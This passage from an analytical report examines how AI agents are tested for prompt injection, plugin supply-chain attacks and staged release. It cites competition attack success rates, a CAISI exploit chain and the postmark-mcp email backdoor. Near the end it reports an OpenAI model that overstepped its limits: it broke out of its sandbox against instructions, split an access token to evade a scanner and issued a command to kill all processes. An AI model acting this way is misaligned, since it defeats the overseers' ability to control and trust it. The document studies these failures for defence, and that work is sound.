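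The average success rate in the paper is higher, at 12.7%, apparently because it is measured per user session instead of per attempt. Attacks hidden in outside material succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. This difference matters for a plugin platform because much of what plugins do is bring in outside material.

The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models, including two that had not taken part. With one attack per scenario, models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten attacks per scenario, most approached 100%. A fixed set of attacks can therefore be a severe test while the attacks are new and come from skilled people, but it becomes easier as developers train against them. OpenAI's o3 joined the contest late, when participants had already practised on other models, and the organisers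 warn that this may have inflated its attack success rate.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor competition with stricter conditions. An attack had to make the agent do something harmful and, in nearly all scenarios, leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers succeeded at least once against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios and against Gemini in all 37. CAISI, which helped with the analysis, noted in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that at least one attack succeeded against every model.

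These rates are lower because an attack counts as successful only if the agent also hides it from the user. Models such as Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 carried out the harmful action in 1% to 3% of cases, but often revealed it afterwards. If an agent pays a thief and then tells the user, the money is still gone, so the rate of harmful actions better reflects how often agents fail.

For every model, successes grew roughly in line with attempts. Even after 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, attackers showed no sign of running out of attacks. Part of the growth came from people reusing what had worked. Attackers succeeded in about 0.5% of attempts on Opus 4.5, or one in 200. But when the researchers reran successful attacks on the same model and scenario, Claude and GPT models failed again at least half the time. The 0.5% therefore reflects how hard it is to find a working attack. Once someone has found one,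 users who encounter it in a similar situation face a much higher failure rate.

Attacks also transferred between models, mostly from more resistant models to less resistant ones. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, but none of the sampled attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, succeeded on Opus 4.5. Attackers who practise on a freely available model may therefore gain little against the most resistant products. An attack that beats one of these products is likely to threaten many others. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

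Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. Real attackers usually know less. But the rates are averages that include beginners' failed attempts, so a skilled attacker with the same information could do better. The researchers advise against using the figures to measure security in real use.

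### Two flaws that seemed harmless

The competitions fixed the target and the place where an attacker could insert text, but red-teamers working on a whole product can look for weaknesses anywhere. CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent this way in July 2025. The OpenAI product can operate a computer and visit websites where the user is logged in. VentureBeat's account of the launch reports that it scored 95% against one class of irrelevant instructions in the browser.

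OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI had early access to an OpenAI agent to learn how it was built, and later red-teamed the released version. CAISI's team found two conventional software flaws but at first thought nobody could exploit them, because other protections stood in the way. The team then combined the flaws with a prompt injection, and this attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, an attacker could have taken remote control of the computer the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report.

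A test of the model alone would have missed the software flaws, and a conventional security review might have dismissed them, as CAISI did at first. The 95% score covered only one class of attack, and multiplying it by scores for other components wouldn't have shown that attacks could be combined. Two safeguards that each work in their own tests can still fail together if breaking one lets an attacker get around the other. CAISI used ChatGPT Agent to help find the flaws, so such work may become easier as the products improve.

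### Prompt-injection figures in 2026

Developers now publish attack success rates in the system cards of new models. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's results on a Gray Swan benchmark that includes other companies' models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* covers OpenAI's August figures, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives its September figures. VentureBeat reports the Claude Opus 4.6 results from Anthropic's February card. The table covers only attacks hidden in outside material.

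| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | up to 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark | up to 15 | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's automated attacker | average per query | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacker | average per query | 0.21% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, safeguards off | 1 | 17.8% |
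| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, safeguards off | up to 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, safeguards on | up to 200 | 57.1% |

These rates can't be used to rank the models. Astra's 0.21% and Opus 5's 0.2% are almost identical, but they come from different attackers in different environments. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate is 3.77% or 20.0%, depending on the test and the number of attempts. The type of tool matters as much. In a constrained coding environment, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts without any safeguards, but it usually failed within 200 attempts when it used a graphical interface.

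The choice of attacks can change the result for a single model about tenfold. Opus 4.5 failed in 0.5% of all attempts in the 2026 competition. It failed in 2.5% of cases when Dziemian and colleagues replayed only attacks that had succeeded against at least one model, and in 4.7% when Gray Swan used its very strong attacks. News reports disagree on what the Gray Swan test covered, with The Decoder describing a general benchmark and VentureBeat a coding environment.

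Rankings also change between tests by the same developer, so someone choosing a model for a plugin platform would pick differently depending on which result they had read. On the Gray Swan benchmark, Claude Sonnet 5 did worst of four recent Anthropic models, with attackers succeeding 5.9% of the time within 15 attempts. Anthropic ran another evaluation in the Opus 5 card with safeguards off and the models reasoning before they acted. Sonnet 5 did best in that one, at 0.93%. Opus 5 was at 3.70%, and Claude Mythos 5, which had nearly matched Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, was at 29.7%.

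OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker, GPT-Red, and also uses GPT-Red evaluations to test them, so some of the drop from 3.77% to 0.21% may reflect familiarity with that attacker. For jailbreaks (attempts by users to get past a model's refusals), OpenAI takes half of its fixed test prompts from an attacker it did not use in training. It also reports how often the model withstands every one of a given number of attempts. The injection figure is an average per query, which is less informative about a persistent attacker.

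The best result in the Opus 5 card is for browser agents. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. Even if these scenarios were independent and typical of future attacks, attacks could still succeed in up to about 2.3% of scenarios (the 95% upper bound from the rule of three).

### How much the defences have gained

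Attack success rates have fallen a great deal. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the success rate within 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark dropped from 5.5% to 2.0%. If each attempt were independent and succeeded at OpenAI's rates, an attacker with 100 tries would succeed 98% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol but 19% of the time against Astra. The average number of attempts per success would rise from about 27 to about 480. This could make many attacks unprofitable, even if a determined attacker still gets through.

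Attacks also take skill. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analysed a ten-day contest in which 217 active players attempted 11 challenges. About 98% completed the introductory challenge, but only about 34% solved the last, which had several layers of defence. The layers slowed people down, but 34% of 217 is about 74 people, and an attacker who succeeds can share the attack with those who failed.

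Bypassing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse took more effort as AISI red-teamed them over several months. AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities, which OpenAI worked to fix during the testing. By the end, according to OpenAI, universal attacks required sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags, which would probably get a real attacker's account banned. AISI had inside access that real attackers lack, so this is good evidence that the safeguards improved. The evidence applies less well to prompt injection. Someone who hides text on a web page may need an account to test the attack, but the finished attack runs in the victims' accounts.

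Fast repairs are the defenders' other advantage. Besides the one-day fix for ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI has given its Atlas browser a newly trained model and stronger safeguards, as eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* reported. The company also has an automated attacker that searches for injections that work against browser agents, according to Gizmodo. But defenders can't start a repair until somebody notices the attack. If an attack reaches 10,000 sessions a day, works half the time and goes unnoticed for a week, a fix on the eighth day comes after about 40,000 successes. Such a delay is plausible, because the attacks in the 2026 competition were designed to go unnoticed by users. A repair may also stop one attack without removing the weakness behind it.

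The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that anyone can remove that weakness. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, its technical director for platforms research, compared prompt injection with an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can stop the older attack completely, because a database can treat what a visitor types as data and never as a command. A language model has no such boundary, so training and filters can make it less likely to follow the wrong instruction but can't guarantee that it won't. He therefore warned against products that claim to "stop" prompt injection.

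Developers have made similar concessions. The Decoder notes that OpenAI admitted the same month that prompt injection may never be fully solved. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* described the 1% success rate of an adaptive attacker in Anthropic's testing as a meaningful risk. The NCSC's argument is about what the technology can guarantee, not how often it fails, so it doesn't imply that the rates must stay high, and the much lower rates since then don't refute it.

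Whether this residual risk is tolerable depends on the use. A 0.2% success rate hardly matters if an injection only spoils a recipe summary, but if the chatbot can empty a bank account, it means 20 emptied accounts for every 10,000 attacks that reach the chatbot. David C recommends assuming that a successful attacker gains direct access to every tool the model can use, and limiting those tools with ordinary software that does not depend on the model's judgement. If the remaining risk is unacceptable for a system, he writes, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs". He also advises developers to monitor failed tool calls, since attackers usually have to refine an attack and their early failures may reveal it.

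## Third-party plugins that change after they are reviewed

An attacker who can't get hostile text past the model can instead publish a plugin, or take over one that people already use. Tests of the chatbot reveal little about this danger because they cover the model only with the plugins that the testers connected, in the versions that existed that day. Most plugins run on their developers' servers, so the company behind the chatbot may approve one without ever having a copy of the code that runs there.

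### What can change after approval

After a plugin is reviewed, its developer can still change its code, which determines what a call does, or its description, which the model reads when choosing a tool. Either can change without the other. *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for securing MCP tools, gives the example of a plugin that asks only for permission to access the internet and change the desktop wallpaper. Weeks later, its provider or an intruder changes what the plugin's server does, and the user's original approval still applies.

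A plugin can also change hands while keeping the name that users trust, because its developer sells it, abandons it or loses control of the account. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, analysed 67,057 MCP servers (the programs behind plugins of this type) in six public registries and found that weak ownership checks would let attackers hijack servers. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) classed over half of the projects in six markets as low-value or abandoned. Abandoned plugins are probably the easiest to take over, since their developers may not notice.

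Even if a plugin stays the same, the user may enable another one beside it. The descriptions of all enabled plugins reach the model in the same conversation, so one plugin can affect how the model uses the rest. The model can also change, and a new one may interpret the same ordinary English description differently. In the 2026 red-teaming competition, many attacks that worked on one model failed on another, so a hostile description that had no effect during review may work on a later model.

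A store with 1,000 plugins contains 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million triples, so reviewing each plugin alone leaves nearly all interactions untested. Testing every pair is conceivable. By the rule of three, it takes 300 sessions without a failure to put a 95% upper bound of 1% on a pair's failure rate, or about 150 million sessions for all the pairs. If a developer ran 10,000 copies of the chatbot and each session took a minute, testing the pairs would take about ten days and testing the triples more than nine years. Each plugin update would require retesting 999 pairs, and a new model would require retesting all of them.

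Most pairs of plugins, however, are never enabled in the same account. The 50 most popular plugins form only 1,225 pairs, and a user with ten plugins enabled has 45. A store could therefore start with the combinations that people use.

### ChatGPT plugins in 2023

Iqbal and colleagues did the first large study of these problems, examining the 268 plugins in OpenAI's store in June 2023. They read each plugin's description and specification, then tried the suspicious ones in ChatGPT. They counted 35 plugins that could harvest users' data, 27 that could help hijack users' accounts elsewhere and 12 that could capture requests meant for another plugin.

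Some plugins affected sessions in which the user had not asked for them. AMZPRO, which helped people write product descriptions for Amazon, had a description that told ChatGPT to reply in English. When the researchers enabled the plugin without using it, ChatGPT answered in English even when they wrote in another language. Expedia's description told the model to use its plugin for any travel question. With two other travel plugins also enabled, ChatGPT sent the researchers' questions to Expedia without asking which plugin they preferred. In another test, they asked to shop through a plugin called Tira, and ChatGPT instead used a different company's plugin that also sold Tira's products, a problem that a reviewer testing Tira alone would not have found.

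OpenAI replied that the issues did not pose a security risk to the platform. The researchers disagreed, saying the issues put users, plugins and the platform at risk. A wrongly routed shopping request can send a customer's data to a company the customer did not choose, even if OpenAI's systems are unharmed.

Iqbal and colleagues considered submitting a potentially malicious plugin to see whether OpenAI's review would catch it, but decided against it because it could harm users. They therefore did not measure how often the review caught such plugins, though they say it relied on a single reviewer. OpenAI said it would remove plugins that changed, but developers hosted the code themselves. The researchers suggested that OpenAI host it instead, as phone app stores do, so that it could inspect each update.

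In 2023, the security researcher Johann Rehberger disclosed two flaws in ChatGPT plugins. One let an attacker inject instructions through the transcript of a YouTube video. The other put users' source code at risk when ChatGPT visited a malicious website through a plugin. In both cases, the malicious text could appear long after the plugin had passed its review.

### How often plugins change

The official MCP registry is a public list that clients use to find servers. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) covers all 21,643 servers listed there in August 2026 and their 72,606 published versions. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or web address. In 40.6%, at least one change had happened without any identifier changing. At least half of the servers that changed did so within a day of first publication.

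Kraishan also found 370 servers that had moved to a different host under the same name. Most of these moves were probably routine, but neither the registry nor a user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The registry doesn't record tool definitions, which are the names, descriptions and input formats that the model sees, so the count leaves out changes to them.

Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, compared 120 copies of the same registry taken over 89 days. Within 30 days, 11.9% of entries changed in some way, and 3.3% had a change to their description. These rates look much lower than Kraishan's, mainly because Kraishan left out servers with a single version. As a share of the whole registry, Kraishan's 51.1% becomes 21%, close to Bharti's rough estimate of 19% over 89 days.

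Changes are also concentrated, with 5% of servers producing 61% of them. But Bharti found that rechecking the 5% of servers that change most would catch only about 10% of the servers whose descriptions changed in the following period. Few servers had changed their description before, and about half of the changes came from servers too new to have a history.

Established companies change their plugins too. PromptArmor, a security company, monitored connectors in the Claude and ChatGPT directories. During its study, Dropbox's connector grew from 8 tools to 24, and the number of tools marked as destructive rose from zero to four. Slack's grew from 14 tools to 32. These are probably ordinary product improvements, but a user who connected Dropbox when it had 8 tools never considered the other 16, and neither did anyone who tested the chatbot with the earlier version.

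Other servers disappear. In *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), the share of remote servers that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in 12 weeks. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) found 68 reportable vulnerabilities in live tests of 414 servers on the public internet. Within three days, 41.6% of Padilla's confirmed servers had disappeared. Testers can't repeat a test on a server that no longer exists, and a chatbot that loses a tool may invent the tool's result.

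### Searching for malicious plugins

Estimates of how many plugins are dangerous vary widely, largely because some surveys count suspicious features and others count confirmed malice. The difference is clearest for skills, which can include small programs that run with the user's full privileges. One earlier scan flagged 26.1% of skills as potentially risky, and Cisco's scanner rated 10.7% as critical. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) confirmed only 157 of 98,380 skills (0.16%) as malicious.

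The team began with a static scan, which looks for suspicious patterns without running anything. It flagged 4,287 skills. The team ran each of these several times in a closed environment containing fake passwords and keys, and recorded what the skill did. This left 762 for two researchers to review by hand. One actor was behind more than half of the 157 confirmed cases. The true number may be higher, because the team never ran the 94,093 skills that passed the first scan. A skill that waits longer than the 60-second time limit before doing harm could also have escaped detection.

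Kraishan checked 294 findings from a scanner for MCP servers by hand and found that only 56% were real. The share ranged from 17% for one class of code flaw to 93% for software dependencies without a fixed version. Correcting for false alarms lowered the share of servers with a serious weakness from 11.1% to about 7.6%. These weaknesses are mostly careless settings, such as letting anyone reach a server without logging in. The scan found no obvious hidden instructions in the tool descriptions it recovered from the code of 14,353 servers, but it could have missed disguised ones.

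When malicious plugins are this rare, a detector that does well on a test with similar numbers of malicious and harmless plugins can overwhelm reviewers with false alarms. *MalSkillBench* (2026) tested detectors on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. The detector with the best balance between missed attacks and false alarms caught 86.6% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 15.5% of the harmless ones. At those rates, it would flag about 136 malicious skills and more than 15,000 harmless ones in Liu and colleagues' collection, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be right. VirusTotal, a scanning service, would raise only about 98 false alarms, but it would find 34 malicious skills and miss 123.

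A scanner's measured false-alarm rate also depends on which harmless skills are used to test it. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) reports a scanner that raised no false alarms on 270 harmless skills, but its developers had generated those skills for the test. They acknowledge that real skills, which routinely run other programs and use the internet, would be a harder test. When *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) pooled skills from 13 sources, trained detectors caught many malicious skills, partly because they flagged skills that looked unfamiliar, including harmless ones. Some cases are also open to dispute. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) scanned about 134,000 skills and found 82 that hid an attack behind a useful function. It counted security-testing tools separately, because whether they are malicious depends on who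 uses them and why.

Registries' own scans have not kept out all malicious skills. *MalSkills* (2026) describes a detector that flagged 620 skills across seven registries. Manual review confirmed that 400 were malicious, and 262 of those came from three registries that already claimed to run security checks.

### The postmark-mcp update

All of these scans examine a plugin as it stands on one day. One plugin that became harmful later was postmark-mcp, which let AI agents send email through the delivery service Postmark. Postmark said it had nothing to do with the plugin, whose developer had used its name without permission. According to Security Boulevard's *Malicious MCP Server Found Quietly Stealing Emails* (2025), the first 15 versions worked as promised, but version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to the developer's server.

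The malicious version came out on 17 September 2025, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*. Koi Security, which discovered it, estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails may have been exposed. Expert Insights' *AI-Assistant MCP Downloaded 1,500 Times Per Week Found Stealing Emails* says the real number is unknown and may be smaller, since the estimate is based on weekly downloads. ThaiCERT reports a total of just over 1,643 downloads before the plugin's removal.

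An attacker can publish harmless versions of a plugin to earn trust, so this plugin's good record did not help predict whether the next version would be safe. After 15 harmless versions, the formula for a series of successful products would still give the sixteenth a 94% chance of being harmless.

A normal test of the chatbot would probably have missed even the malicious version. The model would have called the plugin correctly, the email would have reached the right person, and the plugin would have reported success. A grader reading the complete record of the session would have found nothing wrong, because the plugin added the hidden recipient after the call. To catch the change, testers would have had to read the new code or monitor what the plugin sent out.

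### What the stores check in late 2026

According to OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements*, the company stores a copy of each tool's definition when a developer submits a plugin. After publication, it periodically compares the current definitions with the published ones. New tools stay unavailable until they pass automated checks. If a developer changes an existing tool, ChatGPT keeps using the old definition until the new one passes. Under an earlier rule, quoted in the forum thread *Widget uri versioning and app resubmission*, developers had to resubmit the whole app for review before changing a tool's name or description. The new system lets improvements through faster but relies more on automated checks.

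OpenAI keeps the definition but not a copy of the server's code. If a developer changes only the code, the change reaches users immediately without a new review, as long as the plugin still matches its published definition. A plugin on a remote server could start copying emails, as postmark-mcp did, without changing anything that OpenAI compares. Moving to another host is harder, because a plugin with a new server address must be reviewed as a new plugin. This requirement would catch moves like the 370 that Kraishan found, but not a new owner who takes over the existing address.

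OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* also forbid descriptions that steer the model towards or away from other plugins, which seems to rule out Expedia's 2023 wording. Under the same guidelines, a tool may not direct the model to call another plugin, and plugins may not transfer money. These rules address some interactions between plugins, but neither document describes testing plugins in combination.

Anthropic has two levels of review for its connectors. It scans each submission automatically and by default lists it as a Community connector. It may choose especially useful ones for Verified review, in which people test every tool. In its explanation of the labels, Anthropic says that verification reflects the connector at the time of review and "isn't a security audit". Once a user connects a Community connector, its tools have the same capabilities and access as those of any other connector the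 user has approved.

Developers can change connectors in Anthropic's directory more freely than OpenAI's rules allow. A May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Manage your listing after publishing* told developers that they could add or change tools on their own server without resubmitting, and that there was "no scheduled re-review". Claude would pick up the new tools the next time it connected. Anthropic says in its directory policy that it conducts ongoing reviews, so it may still recheck a connector. Plugins, Anthropic's term for packages it distributes from a code repository, go through automated screening at every update.

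Like ChatGPT, Claude uses the developer's labels to decide when to ask for confirmation. If a developer changes what a tool does but keeps its read-only label, the user may get no warning.

### What each remedy can fix

No single remedy deals fully with all four sources of change.

| Remedy | Changed code or description | New owner | Other plugins | New model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed version | Works if the user or platform holds the code | Works until the next update | No effect | No effect |
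| Signing | Reveals tampering by outsiders | Helps if the new owner lacks the key | No effect | No effect |
| Narrow permissions | Limits the harm | Limits the harm | Limits the harm if the rules cover the whole session | Limits the harm |
| Re-review | Catches changes the store can see | Needs notice of the change | Needs tests of combinations | Needs a new review for each model |
| Removal | Works after discovery | Works after discovery | Works after discovery | Works after discovery |

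To pin a plugin to its approved version, the user's software stores a hash, a short code calculated from the plugin's contents that changes if anyone alters them. Pinning postmark-mcp to version 1.0.15 would have avoided the backdoor, but anyone who first installed version 1.0.16 would have pinned the malicious version. A pinned plugin also misses security repairs. If the code runs on the developer's server, the user can pin only the description, so Iqbal and colleagues' proposal that the platform host the code is still attractive. It would be hard to apply to a service such as Dropbox, whose plugin depends on the company's own systems.

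A digital signature shows who published a version and that nobody has altered it since. It would reveal that an intruder without the developer's key had replaced a plugin, but a developer who turns malicious can sign the harmful update too. Identity checks have a similar limit. They might have stopped someone from publishing under Postmark's name, but according to Expert Insights, the developer used his real name and had several legitimate projects.

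Narrow permissions are the most broadly useful of these measures because they don't depend on knowing what changed. If a plugin can read only one folder, it can't reveal the others, even under a new owner or with a new model. Permissions can also cover combinations of plugins without anyone having to test every pair. For example, a platform could require the user's confirmation before sending any email in a session that has read an outside web page. In a store with 300 plugins that read web pages and 100 that send email, this one rule covers 30,000 pairs. But permissions can't stop a plugin from misusing access it needs. An email plugin must be able to send email, and postmark-mcp could have added its hidden recipient after the user confirmed the message.

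Re-review works best when a change triggers it. Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its hash changes and periodically sweeping the whole registry. Over the last 30 days of the study, about 39 descriptions changed each day. Having a person spend half an hour on each would take about 19 hours of work a day, which a large company could easily staff. But Bharti counted only the registry's short descriptions, so the full workload would be greater. Kraishan proposes that registries also record tool definitions and ask users to consent again when a server moves to another host.

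Changes to code on a developer's server don't trigger a new check, so the store would have to keep testing the running plugin. It could make unannounced calls with fake passwords and email addresses, much as Liu and colleagues did, and see whether anyone uses them. A hostile developer may recognise the store's test accounts and avoid misusing their data, so the calls should look like those of ordinary users. The store would also have to repeat its plugin tests each time a new model is released, because OpenAI's list of changes that require a check covers only changes to the plugin.

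Removing a plugin limits the harm once somebody has found the problem. The registries removed all 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues reported. How much removal helps existing users depends on where the plugin runs. A platform that handles every call itself can cut off a plugin for all users at once. Deleting postmark-mcp from the public package store stopped new downloads, but the copies people had already installed could keep forwarding their email.

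## Limited release as a form of testing

Testers can't reproduce every real inbox, plugin update or patient attacker. A limited release can partly fill these gaps if the developer learns from it and widens access in stages. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so developers also need close monitoring and the ability to pause a release or roll it back. A failure in a small trial harms few people, and the developer can turn it into a test for the next version. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, which announced a trial of a browser extension in August 2025, similarly argues that internal tests can't replicate what people ask for, which sites they visit or how malicious content appears in practice.

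These are good reasons to expect a limited release to uncover new kinds of failure. It is a much stronger claim that a trial with few reported problems proves few failures remain, and that claim depends on who took part, how long the trial ran, and whether anyone would have noticed a failure.

### What a small trial leaves out

Early users are rarely typical. Anthropic looked for trusted testers whose setups were not safety-critical or otherwise sensitive, and advised them not to use the extension on sites involving financial, legal or medical information. This protected the testers, but it meant the trial could show little about how Claude would handle a tax return or a hospital appointment.

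A short trial also ends before people's habits settle. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with its models, including sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. Among those with about 750 sessions behind them, the share was over 40%. Suppose that manual approval stops nine in ten harmful actions and automatic approval stops none. The change from 20% to 40% would then increase the number of harmful actions that go through by about 64%, with the same model. The real effect may well be smaller, because experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.)

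Small trials contain few long tasks. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, but by early January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns lasted over 45 minutes, up from under 25 minutes in late September. A trial with 1,000 turns would contain about one that long. The longest turns then became somewhat shorter while the number of users doubled, and Anthropic suspects that the new users were part of the reason. Monitoring results can therefore change because the users change, even if the product stays the same.

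Attackers have little reason to target a small trial. Suppose a malicious web page reaches one user in 10,000 each week and the attack works one time in ten. The attacker would get about one victim every two years in a trial with 1,000 users, but 100 a week in a release with 10 million. A trial can therefore pass without an attack because the product has too few users to be worth attacking, and it loses that protection as the release grows.

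### The arithmetic of stages

Suppose a stage of n sessions ends without a failure. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/n. If the next stage is ten times larger, the number of failures it could bring is up to

3/n × 10n = 30

The result doesn't depend on n, because each clean stage lowers the upper bound on the failure rate tenfold, but the next stage has ten times as many sessions. Up to 30 failures can occur when going from 1,000 sessions to 10,000, or from 100,000 to a million. If monitoring catches only half of all failures, the bound doubles to 60, of which the developer would see about 30.

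If one stage of a limited release passes without a failure and the next stage is ten times larger, an observer who started out treating every failure rate as equally likely would give the larger stage only about a one in 11 chance of also passing without a failure.

Smaller steps reduce the number of failures per step. If each stage is only twice as large as the last, the bound is six failures instead of 30. At a month per step, growing from 1,000 sessions to about a million would then take ten months instead of three.

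A developer who notices the first failure immediately and stops the release never reaches 30 failures. Gradual release therefore depends at least as much on fast detection as on the size of the stages. The calculation also assumes that people use the chatbot in the same way at every stage and that attackers do not arrive later.

### OpenAI's long-running model

In July 2026, OpenAI gave the fullest public account of a limited release that uncovered problems. Two months earlier, it had announced that the internal model involved, which was designed to work on its own for very long periods, had disproved a mathematical conjecture by Paul Erdős. OpenAI's staff were using the model on a limited basis, under monitoring, when they saw failures that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had missed.

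In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit them on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, a point at which earlier models had given up, and then published its entry. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six successive record entries cited it. OpenAI describes this run as an internal evaluation, so some of what it learned from "internal use" came from a test.

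In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the server that scored them. A scanner stopped it after detecting an access token, which works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running, so the scanner never processed the whole token. A check that examines one action at a time can miss this kind of sequence.

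OpenAI paused access to the model. It built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that reads the whole session and can pause it. OpenAI then replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One miss was a command to kill every process the model had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out before it ran. OpenAI restored limited access and said it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

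The limited release worked as its supporters say it should, because it revealed a new kind of failure while few people had access, and OpenAI acted on it. The evidence that the repair worked is weaker. The replay tested the safeguards on the kind of incident that OpenAI had just designed them to catch, and OpenAI did not publish how many tasks it replayed or how many sessions have run since access resumed.

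Mowshowitz praised the pause and the candour of the report, but objected that OpenAI had restored a model that still tried to get round its restrictions. He argued that iterative deployment can work if developers use it to find and fix the underlying problem, but that the danger grows as models improve if developers only patch each new symptom. He also pointed out that OpenAI learned of many escapes because the models announced them, so it might never discover an escape that a model did not announce.

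Later events give his objection some support. OpenAI paused training again in late September after finding that agents searching American government websites during the summer had gone beyond their instructions. It expected to have to "hit pause" again as new problems emerged, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). Iterative deployment requires developers to stop and repair each problem, but having to do so repeatedly suggests that the underlying tendency remains.

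### The Claude for Chrome pilot

Anthropic piloted a browser extension that let Claude read pages, click buttons and fill in forms in the user's own browser, starting with 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan. Before the pilot, Anthropic tested the extension with 123 prompt-injection cases from 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one successful attack, an email claimed that messages needed deleting for security reasons, and Claude deleted the user's emails without asking. On a separate set of four attack types specific to browsers, such as form fields that people can't see, the safeguards cut the success rate from 35.7% to zero.

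Willison (2025) called the 11.2% attack success rate "still a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that such a product should be released without fully reliable protection. But Anthropic measured that rate in an experimental autonomous mode. By default, Claude needed the user's approval for high-risk actions such as purchases, and Anthropic blocked it from financial sites. A user could still approve a bad action, but the rate overstates how often an attack would have succeeded against a careful tester.

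Anthropic opened its Claude in Chrome extension to all Max subscribers in November 2025. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* reports an attack success rate of about 1% for an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. In 2026, Anthropic released the extension on every paid plan and published new results in *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. No attack in its original test succeeded against the newest models, so Anthropic replaced that test with stronger attacks from professional red-teamers.

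| Model and safeguards | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025, before new safeguards | 123 cases | 23.6% |
| August 2025, with new safeguards | 123 cases | 11.2% |
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 safeguards | Automated attacker, known techniques | about 1% |
| Opus 4.5, no added safeguards | Stronger attacks, 2026 | 17.6% |
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 safeguards | Stronger attacks, 2026 | 16.7% |
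| Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, 2026 safeguards | Stronger attacks, 2026 | 0% |
| Fable 5, 2026 safeguards | Stronger attacks, 2026 | 0.3% |

When Anthropic widened access in November, its best evidence was the 1% figure. The stronger attacks later succeeded 16.7% of the time against the same model with that month's best safeguards, only slightly less than the 17.6% without them. The tests differ in more than attack strength, so the rates aren't strictly comparable. Still, 1% would have been far too low as an estimate of the risk from new attacks.

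The newer results are much better, but the same caution applies. Anthropic doesn't state how many attacks the test contained, so readers can't use the rule of three to calculate an upper bound from a rate of zero. Anthropic's safety guide for the extension gives a rate below 0.08% for Opus 4.8, also against a combination of techniques already known to work.

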